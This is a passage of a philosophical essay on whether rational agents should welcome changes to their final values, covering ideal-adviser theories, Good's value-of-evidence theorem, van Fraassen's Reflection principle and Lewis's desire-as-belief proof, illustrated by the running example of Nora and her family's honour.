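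Sobel still thinks that informed-desire theories are the most plausible account of well-being available. But his kiss problem arises on a small scale even when there are only two lives to compare. After her year, Nora may remember what it was like to care about honour without question, but she can't do it any more, so she can only compare the two lives as she is after the change.

### Why idealise, if there is nothing to track?

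David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions why we should consult an improved self at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because whatever the watch showed would be right.

Enoch thinks that people who explain value by desires are in the second position. If Nora's desires make things good for her, he asks why they don't use her actual desires. Actual desires give absurd results, since people want things that disappoint them, but Enoch calls it ad hoc to idealise only to avoid those results. He suspects that consulting an informed self seems sensible because people already believe, perhaps without noticing, in values that the informed self would be better at detecting. He exempts theorists who openly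 propose to revise what people mean by "value", and Sobel notes that many leading idealisers did so.

Sobel replies that the idealisation tracks what the options are really like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. They needn't think there is a correct favourite apart from the taster's liking, but they want that liking to respond to the ice cream rather than the toothpaste. Similarly, a desire that accurate information would destroy is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it is. Sobel adds that the theory is unlikely to have been rigged to give familiar answers, since the adviser's opinions are so hard to find out.

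This answer works well for ice cream, and for people who marry a high-school sweetheart and regret it. It applies less clearly to Nora, who knows family honour from experience. She may be wrong about what life would be like without it. But if she has no false beliefs about honour itself, she already wants it as it is, and Sobel's reason for consulting an informed self gives no grounds for overruling her. Sobel confines his defence to well-being, and admits that subjectivism becomes far more contentious away from matters of taste.

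Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey holds that both sides have missed the different purposes an idealisation can serve, and that subjectivism itself requires an idealisation, though not the usual one.

### When the order of learning matters

Railton's theory depends on an assumption that he calls "a big 'if'" in a footnote. He reasons that we often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would change their desires, and that many small changes could add up to full information. These changes lead to a single A-plus only if their order doesn't affect the final result.

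For beliefs, order makes no difference under conditionalization. Whether someone learns E or F first, they end with the credence they earlier had in X given both E and F. In the card example, the credence in an ace is 4/42 whatever order the ten cards come off the pack.

But what a person desires may depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Suppose Nora reads the Stoics first and decides that reputation doesn't matter. When she then reads the anthropologists, the honour codes they describe seem elaborate and foolish to her. If she reads the anthropologists first, she comes to see honour as the way people without lawyers or savings keep one another safe, and the Stoics then seem to her like men secure enough not to care about it. She has read the same books either way, but there may be no later fact that would lead her to the same view in both cases.

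Both versions satisfy the definition of Nora-Plus, but they give opposite advice. One adviser considers Nora's present concern for family honour a mistake, and the other does not. A realist could say that one of them had gone wrong, but this theory provides no further standard for deciding between them, because the advisers' wants were supposed to settle the matter. The same change is a correction according to one adviser and a corruption according to the other, so Nora can turn down the first sequence of books without rejecting any truth about value. If she has to pick a sequence, it is hard to see what she could base her choice on except her present values, as a defender of the preservation argument thought she should all along.

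In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) looks for a way to select the right procedure for idealizing values and doesn't find one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns altruists into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it call it brainwashing, while those who have read it say it opened their eyes. This leaves open whether an ideal self should read the novel.

If a person's present attitudes determine which idealisation counts, those attitudes become infallible, and they may conflict anyway. If the person's idealised attitudes determine it, the answer is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, because someone whom a process had turned into a paperclip maximiser could sincerely approve of that process afterwards. Full information seems the most neutral standard, but Carlsmith thinks that a fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size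 of a galaxy. It might urge him to fill the world with patterns of light whose point he could never grasp, when he might reasonably prefer a world of happy puppies.

Carlsmith still thinks that some ways of living would be mistakes for him. Spending his life eating bricks would be one, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would do it. The correction argument still holds wherever those selves agree. Where they disagree, he thinks that hypothetical selves can advise but can't decide, and that "you have to actively create yourself".

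Eliezer Yudkowsky had built a similar restriction into *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky knew that harder extrapolations might produce a wide range of answers, which he called "spread". He wanted the AI to act only where the extrapolated wishes converge.

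That is a sensible rule for something with great power over people who haven't agreed to its plans, but it doesn't restore a single target. An adviser who followed it would have nothing to tell Nora about family honour if her branches disagreed. The phrase "the people we wished we were" also relies on present wishes, and Carlsmith points out that people are often torn over which self they wish to be.

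### What Smith took back

Smith's theory would have solved the problem of branching, because under it all the branches would meet. In 2024, thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, he said that his attempt to show this had failed.

Smith explains the failure with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each examines the other's premises and finds grounds that satisfy him for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. Smith can't settle whether either is mistaken by saying that the better reasoner is the one who ends up knowing what is desirable, because he had defined the desirable as what good reasoners end up desiring. In 1994 he had tried to disqualify some reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he never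 showed how to identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were correct.

Smith still holds that moral facts give everyone reasons, whatever they happen to want, and he still explains value by the desires of an ideal self. His new argument for convergence starts by defining agents as things that form beliefs about means and act to satisfy their desires. Like parasites, agents can be better or worse examples of their kind. An ideal agent *robustly* does what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different. But its own later desires can get in the way, and so can other agents. Smith infers that all possible ideal agents must share two desires, one for everyone to have the capacities for knowledge and for satisfying their desires, and one not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities.

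An obvious objection is that people may have no reason to care about being good examples of agents. Someone can be a poor example of a burglar and have no reason to improve. Enoch pressed this point in 2006 against attempts to derive norms from agency. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aims that agency is supposed to involve. Defenders usually answer that anyone who asks for a reason is already an agent and can't step outside that role. That may be true, but it doesn't show that agents must want to be ideal ones. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

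Even if the new argument works, Smith has given up convergence on everything except helping and not interfering. He now says he was wrong to want convergence on non-moral ends, because their arbitrariness allows people to choose how to live. Ideal agents may live very differently from one another, and may change how they live over time. So Nora's concern for family honour is a mistake only if it leads her to interfere with people or neglect them.

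One of those people is her later self. Suppose Nora accepts the year but first signs her savings over to a family trust, so that whoever she has become by the end must keep paying for the old obligations. On Smith's new view, she has a reason not to do that. It is less clear that she has any reason to let that later self come into being.

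## When a rational agent welcomes evidence, from 1967

The correction argument makes Nora's reluctance to spend the year reading look irrational, because a rational agent isn't supposed to resist updating its beliefs on evidence. The British statistician I. J. Good proved something close to that premise in 1967, but one of the assumptions in his proof fails when a final value changes.

### Good's theorem

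Good was answering a question from A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains with Ayer's example of a horse called Eclipse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse can work out one probability that it will win, and someone who knows a lot more can work out another. On the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, everyone would rather bet using the second.

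Good argued that people who look at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as people who don't. Suppose Nora's neighbours say that her great-grandfather stole the strip of land between the two houses. She can have the old parish records published (act A), or she can sign a joint statement that the matter is closed (act B). Let G be the proposition that the records clear him. Publishing is worth 10 to her if G is true and 0 if it isn't, because she cares only about her family's honour in this case. Signing is worth 5 either way. Her credence in G is 0.6.

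Decision theorists call these numbers utilities, and they rank acts by expected utility, the average of an act's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If Nora chooses now, publishing has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is more than 5, so she publishes.

But suppose a friend at the archive offers to show her the records first. There is a 60% chance that the records clear him, in which case she will publish and get 10, and a 40% chance that they don't, in which case she will sign and get 5. The expected utility of looking first is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The table shows how much each possibility contributes to each total.

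| | Records clear him | Records don't clear him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sign now | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Look, then choose | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If Nora chooses now, she has to take one of the first two rows as a whole, but if she looks first, she can take the larger number from each column. The proof is that the sum of the largest numbers in each column is at least the total of any single row. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result, then Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

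Even inconclusive evidence can be worth having. If the friend only remembers the records, and her memory is right 80% of the time whatever they contain, asking her first is worth 7. If her memory is right only 55% of the time, Nora will publish whatever the friend tells her, so asking is worth 6, the same as not asking. Evidence raises the expected value of a decision only if it might change that decision. Even then, the gain isn't guaranteed, since an honest friend can still remember wrongly.

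Frank Ramsey sketched a version of Good's theorem in the 1920s but never published it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

### What the proof takes for granted

The evidence has to be free, so getting it must not cost money or make any of the options worse. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but if she reads a plot summary first, she will know who did it and prefer the biography. She is better off choosing without the summary.

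Gathering evidence also mustn't interfere with what the choice depends on. In an Abbott and Costello film scene that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check that it's dry, so it's already used up when it's needed.

The agent also has to be sure that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the act that looks best. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. This prisoner should avoid observing things, and so should someone who reasons well from the evidence but then always picks the worst option.

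Finally, the agent's utilities have to stay fixed. This assumption is easy to overlook because looking at parish records seems unlikely to change them. Suppose, though, that Nora can see the records only as part of the year of reading. By the end she will know what they contain, but she will no longer care about family honour. She will sign the statement whatever the records say, because signing is less trouble. By her present utilities, signing regardless is worth 5 and publishing now is worth 6, so she would do worse by waiting even though she would know more.

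The later Nora can still take a different number from each column of the table, but she no longer takes the larger one. The proof works only if the same utilities guide the later choice and measure the result. If the two sets of utilities differ, the inequality doesn't follow, so Good's theorem can't show that a rational agent should welcome a change in its final values.

Good's proof gives no reason to measure the result by the utilities Nora will have afterwards. By those utilities, signing is fine and she loses nothing from the year. But as Everitt and colleagues pointed out, an agent that always judged the future by the utilities it would have then would welcome any change that left it easy to please.

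The theorem could apply to moral inquiry if Nora's only final value were doing whatever is really worthwhile, because her utilities would then stay fixed while she learned whether honour is worthwhile. But if we describe her that way, she never loses a final value.

### Rational people who would rather not know

Good's theorem has exceptions even when nobody's values change. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with a single hand and an unmarked face. The hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59, and someone who looks at it can tell where it is only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is in fact odd. Looking misleads her in the same way when the number is even, leaving her two-thirds confident that it is odd.

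Now suppose she can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither. After looking, she will always buy the losing bet. Since she can work this out beforehand, she should not look.

She conditionalizes correctly throughout. But Good's proof requires the possible results of looking to exclude one another, as the columns of the table do, and "52, 53 or 54" overlaps with "53, 54 or 55". The example also requires that she can't tell exactly which result she got, since otherwise she could work out the hand's position from the middle of the range. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, whereas "look before you leap, if looking is free" was supposed to be a platitude.

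Lara Buchak defends a different kind of exception. On her risk-weighted theory, a rational person may care about how an act's possible outcomes are spread out as well as about their average. This can make sense of a well-known pattern of choices, which Ahmed and Salow describe with a lottery over the numbers 1 to 100:

1. In the first choice, one ticket pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, and the other pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. Most people take the first ticket.
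2. In the second choice, both tickets also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100. The second ticket is now a certain million, and most people take it.

Anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the same way both times, because the extra million is the same for both tickets. Suppose someone with the usual preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, the two choices become identical, so whatever she then prefers will go against one of her original preferences. If the number is higher than 11, both tickets pay the same, so finding out doesn't help her choose. In at least one of the two choices, then, she has a reason not to find out.

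Evidence that doesn't settle a question can move someone's credence away from the truth as well as towards it. According to the standard theory, the possible benefits always outweigh that risk, but someone who gives more weight to risk needn't agree.

People whose credences aren't exact numbers may also have reason to avoid evidence. Good himself raised this worry in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld, who later pursued such questions with Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a cautious person can choose between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 if the coin is heads and nothing if it is tails. She ranks options by the lowest expected utility her credences allow, so she takes the bet, which is worth 5. Someone has also drawn a ball from an urn that may contain any mixture of black and white balls, so her credence that the ball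 is black covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

Before choosing, she can find out whether the coin and ball "match" (heads with black, or tails with white). If they match, the coin is heads exactly if the ball is black, so her credence in heads also spreads over the whole range. The lowest value of the bet falls to 0, and she takes the 4. The same happens if they don't match, so by her earlier reckoning she would have done better not to find out.

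These cases don't help the preservation argument much. The people in them avoid evidence because they expect to choose badly after getting it, not because they want to keep a belief. But the cases do show that the claim "a rational agent never resists updating on evidence" is too strong, even for beliefs about clocks and coins.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

Nora can't know beforehand what the records will show, but she can ask whether to trust what she will believe after seeing them. Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984) that a rational person always trusts her later beliefs. This is his Reflection principle:

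P_now(X, given that P_later(X) = r) = r

In other words, if Nora supposes that she will be 90% confident of something tomorrow, she should be 90% confident of it today on that supposition. It follows that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, as it does in the face-down card example. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes the principle as a requirement that people treat their future selves as experts.

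David Christensen (1991) objected that some future selves aren't experts. Suppose I am about to take a drug that will make me confident I can fly. Reflection would absurdly require me to be confident now that I'll be able to fly, on the supposition that the drug will convince me of it. Maher gives the similar example of drunkenness, since it seems right to discount in advance the opinions one will form while drunk. Forgetting is another exception. Next year I won't remember what I ate this morning, but that gives me no reason to doubt now that it was eggs.

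Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee her a loss. But *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that his argument relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, someone who violates Reflection but still conditionalizes isn't open to a sure loss, whereas someone who updates by any other rule is. So a person can distrust the drug without giving up conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence.

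Van Fraassen (1995), answering his critics, noted that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will disturb his judgement. In Skyrms's version, Ulysses expects the song to make him think that the rocks are safe. Even supposing that he will think so, he now considers them dangerous. It would be foolish of him not to resist this change in his beliefs, so he tries to avoid hearing the song and makes sure that he can't steer the ship if he does hear it.

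Skyrms concludes that someone who satisfies Reflection about a coming change in her beliefs regards that change as learning. He also proves that Good's theorem requires little more than Reflection. She needn't conditionalize on definite evidence, and may just be about to sit and think. As long as she trusts the credences she will end up with, and the other assumptions hold, she can expect to choose at least as well afterwards. The unmarked clock fails this test because, on the supposition that looking will make her two-thirds confident that the number is even, she should now be certain that it is odd.

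### A parallel for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a similar principle for desires, which he calls Desire Reflection. It requires that how desirable a person finds something now equal the average of how desirable she expects to find it later.

Arntzenius's example of a violation is someone who has a standing order for orange juice each morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to change the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but she knows that tomorrow she'll pay 10 cents to change it back. A merchant can take both payments and give her the orange juice she would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that she might foresee this and refuse to make the first payment, but he still finds such foreseeable switches deeply worrying.

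The principle allows people's tastes to change. Someone who likes bananas today and expects to like oranges tomorrow can already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. But if family honour is one of Nora's final values, she now wants next year's insults answered whether or not she'll still care about them then. If she accepts the offer, she expects to want to let them pass. So her desires violate Desire Reflection, and they would violate it equally if she learned that the sect was coming to kidnap her. It would be harsh to call her irrational for that. The unrestricted principle seems to have the same problem when someone expects a sect to change her desires that Reflection has when she expects a drug to change her beliefs.

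Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle than the unrestricted one, that conditionalizing on evidence shouldn't by itself cause a violation. This still rules out some theories of choice. Suppose Mary can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B holds $1, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in A only if he expected her to take A alone. If she values her acts by what they are evidence for, as evidential decision theory recommends, taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. But she knows that once she sees what is in the boxes, taking both will look better by $1, whatever they contain. Skyrms points out that someone who reasons like this would refuse to look inside the boxes even for free.

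To support the weaker principle, Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with the same credences and utilities as you and then learns something he isn't allowed to pass on. He can only tell you how to act. Surely you should take his advice. If your later self differs from you only in having more information, you should trust her in the same way.

*Desire Reflection* gives a short proof that if a person trusts her later beliefs, she should also trust her later desires. The proof assumes that only new evidence can change her desires, which excludes changes with other causes, called "knocks on the head" in the paper. Under that assumption, if she knows that she will want something to a certain degree, she knows that she will get evidence which supports wanting it to that degree.

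The friend in Arntzenius's argument shares your utilities, but Nora's later self doesn't share Nora's. Her later self is more like a well-read friend who has never cared about family honour. Nora could reasonably ask such a friend what the parish records contain, but she has less reason to let the friend decide what to do about them.

### Learning and damage

The correction argument therefore needs a more careful third premise: a rational agent welcomes belief changes it expects to be learning and resists those it expects to be damage. This explains why the card player looks at the ten cards and Ulysses avoids the song, but even this premise holds only for agents with exact credences who maximise expected utility, as Buchak's cautious choosers show.

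To use the premise, a defender of the correction argument has to say when a change in values counts as learning. One possibility is to apply Reflection to judgements of worth. Suppose Nora asks herself how likely it is that honour is worthless, given that a year of reading will convince her it is. If she answers "very likely", she regards the year as learning, but if she answers that being convinced would only show how persuasive her new friends are, she regards the year as damage.

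This test measures only what she expects. A man raised to believe that every book from outside his village is a trick will expect damage from all of them, good or bad, and he can be consistent in this. If he distrusted the outsiders' geography books too, he might notice that their maps get people where they want to go. It is much less clear what he could notice in favour of the outsiders' values unless he already shared some of them.

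## Lewis's proof against desire as belief, from 1988

According to the fourth premise of the correction argument, a rational agent's final values change to match its beliefs about what is valuable. David Lewis tested an exact version of this idea, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis. It holds that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as it believes the thing to be good. Lewis proved that no agent can keep to this thesis while updating on evidence in the standard way.

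### Putting numbers on desires

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) begins with a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. An anti-Humean, who thinks that beliefs about the good necessarily come with desires, says that your belief led you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold, and that you acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

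That reply leaves open whether a rational person could have had the belief without the cold desire. To make the question precise, Lewis used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey. In *Desire as belief II* (1996), he describes people's actions as serving their values according to their credences. C(A) is a person's credence in A, and V(A) is how much she would welcome the news that A is true. Jeffrey calculates V(A) by dividing A into the different ways it might come true, S₁, S₂ and so on, and averaging their values:

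V(A) = Σᵢ C(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Suppose Nora hears a rumour that her cousin is getting married. The marriage would be worth 8 to her if the partner is kind and 2 if not. She thinks that if her cousin is getting married, there is a 75% chance the partner is kind. The news is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. This figure doesn't depend on how likely she thinks the marriage is, because the formula uses only the probabilities of what else would be true if the marriage were happening.

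Lewis writes Å, pronounced "A-halo", for the proposition that A is good. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the thesis is that for every proposition A and every rational agent,

V(A) = C(Å)

Smokers who know that smoking is bad for them don't refute this, since it is a claim about rational agents. The meaning of "good" doesn't matter much either. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that Å could be the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. It could also be the proposition that Nora-Plus, Nora's fully informed self, would want A for her. So if Lewis's proof works, it is a problem for ideal-adviser versions of the correction argument as well as realist ones.

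### The proof

Let A be the proposition that Nora's uncle has apologised to the neighbours. Lewis's first proof used evidence that shifts credences without making anything certain, and he later called it needlessly complicated. The simpler proof of 1996 goes like this:

1. The thesis is true of Nora now, so V(A) = C(Å).
2. Suppose she learns that her uncle has apologised. V(A) stays the same, because Jeffrey's formula already calculated it on the supposition that A is true. This step has become known as Invariance.
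3. By conditionalization, her credence in Å becomes C(Å | A), which was her credence that an apology is good given that he has made one.
4. The thesis must still be true of her after she learns this, so V(A) now equals C(Å | A).
5. But V(A) hasn't changed, so C(Å) = C(Å | A).

Line 5 means that A and Å are independent, so learning that her uncle has apologised must not change how confident Nora is that apologising is good. This may hold at first, but it has to keep holding whatever else she learns, and some evidence makes it false.

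Suppose Nora thinks A and Å are each 50% likely and independent, which gives her four equally likely possibilities. Then a well-informed aunt tells her, "Either he's apologised already or it would be a good thing if he did." This rules out the possibility that A and Å are both false, and conditionalization scales up the other three equally.

| | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| He has apologised, and apologising is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
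| He has apologised, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He hasn't apologised, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He hasn't apologised, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Nora's credence that an apology is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 (the first and third rows added together). Her credence that it is good *given* that he has apologised is still 1/2, because the first two rows are equal. So line 5 is now false, and the thesis can't be true of her in every state of mind that evidence might lead her to.

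V(A) hasn't changed either. If her uncle has apologised, the aunt's remark was bound to be true, so it gives Nora no information about what an apology would be worth. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, use this fact to shorten the proof. They also show that the thesis can still hold after a remark like the aunt's, with V(A) equal to C(Å), only if Nora already gave no credence to the fourth row. She would have to be certain, for anything that might not be good, that if it isn't good, it has happened.

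The gap can be much larger. If Nora had thought there was only one chance in 1,000 that her uncle had apologised, and one in 10 that an apology would be good, the remark would raise her credence in Å to about 99% and leave V(A) at 10%. Hájek and Pettit (2004) conclude in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weakening the thesis to say that desire and belief are nearly equal, or proportional, does not help.

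The equation can still be true of one agent at one moment, but even then it has odd results. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, imagines Frederick, who wants only that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Let A say that everything is as it ought to be *and* it rains tomorrow. Given A, everything is certainly as it ought to be, so by the equation Frederick must be certain that A ought to be the case. But everything might also be as it ought to be if it stays dry tomorrow, so he must give some credence to the claim that A ought *not* to be the case. He therefore can't rule out that A and its negation are both obligatory. It is strange that wanting what ought to be should commit anyone to the possibility of such dilemmas, though some philosophers do believe in them.

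### What the proof does to the correction argument

The third premise of the correction argument relies on conditionalization, and the fourth relies on a match between desires and beliefs about value. If "match" means "equal", Lewis has shown that no rational agent can always satisfy both premises. After the aunt's remark, Nora could keep her desire equal to her belief by refusing to raise her credence in Å, but then she would be resisting evidence. If she accepts the evidence, her desire will no longer equal her belief.

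She might instead raise her desire to 2/3 by coming to care more about the outcomes in which her uncle has apologised. Lewis's proof assumes that the values of complete outcomes stay fixed, but a defender of the correction argument thinks that an agent's most basic values can change. Still, the remark would be a peculiar reason to change them, since she learned nothing from it about what those outcomes would be like. Good's theorem, that free evidence is worth having, also no longer applies once her utilities change.

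Oddie wrote in 1994 that if Lewis's proof is sound, no argument could come closer to reducing realism about value to absurdity, but he thinks it isn't sound. The proof also threatens expressivists. They can't avoid it just by denying that moral judgements are true or false, because it depends on how credences change and has no premise about truth. Russell and Hawthorne show that related proofs need only two rules of updating: the order in which someone learns things doesn't matter, and learning the same thing twice has no further effect.

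### Wanting what an act would bring about

In the version of the story where the apology has almost certainly not happened, Nora's desire for one seems too weak, since her aunt has more or less told her that it would be good. V(A) stays low because it measures how welcome the *news* of an apology would be, and that news would weaken the remark as evidence that apologising is good, since her aunt might only have meant that he had already apologised. But Nora wouldn't weaken that evidence by persuading her uncle to apologise.

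Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean who measures desires this way can escape Lewis's proof, because step 2 no longer follows. In Nora's case, the causal value of an apology would rise to 99% along with her belief, which seems right.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, but he thought desirability was a separate matter. He would have told Mary to take both boxes. Yet if she woke the next day unable to remember what she had done, she would hope that she had taken only one, since people who take one usually end up richer. Byrne and Hájek find it odd to separate desirability from rational choice in this way, because someone could then want one thing most, all things considered, have it entirely in her power, and rationally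 do the opposite.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that causal decision theory escapes Lewis's proof. Causal decision theorists disagree about how to calculate what an act would bring about, and one common method uses objective chances. An ideally rational person who knew all the chances would have credences equal to them, so Williams runs Lewis's proof again on the chances and gets the same contradiction. He finds one causal theory consistent with the desire-as-belief thesis. That theory uses the probability of statements of the form "if A were true, B would be".

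Williams thinks this theory gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you flip a coin a billion times and one sweet if you refuse, but you go to hell if every flip lands heads. On some accounts of counterfactuals, it is true that if you flipped the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. The theory then gives hell no weight and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

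His argument about chances is less convincing for moral uncertainty. It assumes a person who knows all the chances and is still unsure whether A is good. That is easy to imagine if the goodness of an apology depends on a coin toss, but if Nora is unsure whether family honour matters in itself, it is hard to see what the objective chance that it matters could be. A causal version of the thesis restricted to moral uncertainty like Nora's may survive, although Lewis meant the thesis to apply to every proposition.

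Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis's refutation may apply only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Neither suggestion helps much in defending the correction argument, which is about ideally rational agents and relies on a premise from decision theory.

### Letting "good" refer to something else

Williams prefers to question whether every piece of evidence in Lewis's proof is something a person could learn on its own. He thinks it isn't obvious that anyone can get purely factual information without changing their views about what is good. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) develop a similar restriction. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative part, such as the physical facts, and an evaluative part, such as the facts about goodness. The agent's credence in a whole world is her credence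 in the first part multiplied by her credence in the second.

On this model, learning a purely factual proposition never changes a purely evaluative belief, so A and Å can stay independent. The model excludes the aunt's remark as evidence because it mixes fact and value. Bradley and List don't claim that people can always separate facts from values this way, and the aunt's remark is an ordinary thing to say. Their model also seems to imply that Nora could read any number of histories of vendettas without learning whether feuding is good.

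They reduce this problem by suggesting that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to *complete* descriptions of the non-evaluative facts. Such a description would already include everything that feuding does to families, so reading more history wouldn't be relevant to whether that whole course of events was good. But the thesis then no longer covers ordinary objects of desire, such as an apology.

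In Lewis's thesis, Å is the same proposition for everyone, whatever they believe. Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" vary, suggesting that for each agent at each time there is *some* proposition whose credence equals V(A), but not always the same one. An early form of subjectivism, for example, takes "It is good that he apologised" to mean "I approve of his apologising". When the aunt's remark changes Nora's attitudes, it can also change what would make this sentence true when she says it. If it does, the proposition that rose to 2/3 is no longer the one her desire has to match.

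Lewis had considered this reply and thought it too easy. He had rejected a similar proposal about "if" sentences because it made disagreements and changes of mind impossible to explain. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in what they approve of is a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to argue about.

That may be enough to explain a quarrel between Nora and her cousin, but it is a problem for the correction argument. Before her year of reading, Nora says that family honour is good, and afterwards she says that it isn't. Both statements could be true, in which case she hasn't corrected anything. She could say that she formed one of the two attitudes badly, but then she needs a standard for forming attitudes well, and theories of ideal advisers had trouble supplying one.

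Hájek and Pettit offer another version that keeps goodness fixed and lets only "right" vary. The right option for Nora is the one with the best expected results according to her own credences. She can then be mistaken about what is good. But this version connects her desire to do something with her belief that it is right, and leaves open whether her final values follow her beliefs about the good.

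### Giving up Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2 of the proof. Jeffrey's theory usually sets the neutral point, zero, at the value of a statement that is bound to be true, such as "either it will rain or it won't", because hearing it is no news. Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of surviving the day. Learning that you will survive might be worth +5 and learning that you won't −5, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. If your chance of surviving is 90% and the gap between the outcomes is still 10, the values must be +1 and −9. Once you are certain to survive, the news that you will is worth nothing. So V(A) changes when you learn A, falling to neutral if A is something you wanted.

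Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that complete outcomes already include the facts about what is good, so changing your mind about what is good can't change how much you value a complete outcome, only how likely you think it is. His example is a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer agony forever. He says he has to value that case highly, since by hypothesis it would be good, though he gives it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument needs complete outcomes that include facts about their own goodness, and that an anti-Humean needn't believe in such outcomes.

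The strength of this reply depends on what the numbers measure. In the survival example, the gap between living and dying is always 10, and only the neutral point moves. If the values of complete outcomes are fixed on one scale, as in Williams's statement of the proof, Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula. Stefánsson argues in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Invariance is incompatible with certain assumptions of decision theory, but reports that Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

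Dropping Invariance while keeping the desire-as-belief thesis has a strange result. Once Nora was certain that her mother had recovered from an illness, her desire for the recovery would be neutral, so her credence that the recovery was good would have to be at the neutral level too. If she were certain instead that her mother had died, her credence that the *death* was good would have to be at that same level. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that beliefs about goodness vary in this way, but say that this comes from how the scale is set and that the ranking of outcomes from better to worse needn't change. Their view is consistent, but "good" then means something like "better than I already expected", which isn't what Nora hopes to find out about family honour.

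### The wrong thesis to refute

Many of Lewis's critics think that anti-Humeans never needed the desire-as-belief thesis. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, counts Ruth Weintraub (2007) and Daskal (2010) among them. Russell and Hawthorne explain one problem with the thesis, which is that it confuses how likely a thing is to be good with how good it might be. If a box almost certainly contains something slightly good, such as a pair of socks, but has a small chance of containing a deadly python, getting it is very probably good, yet nobody should want it much.

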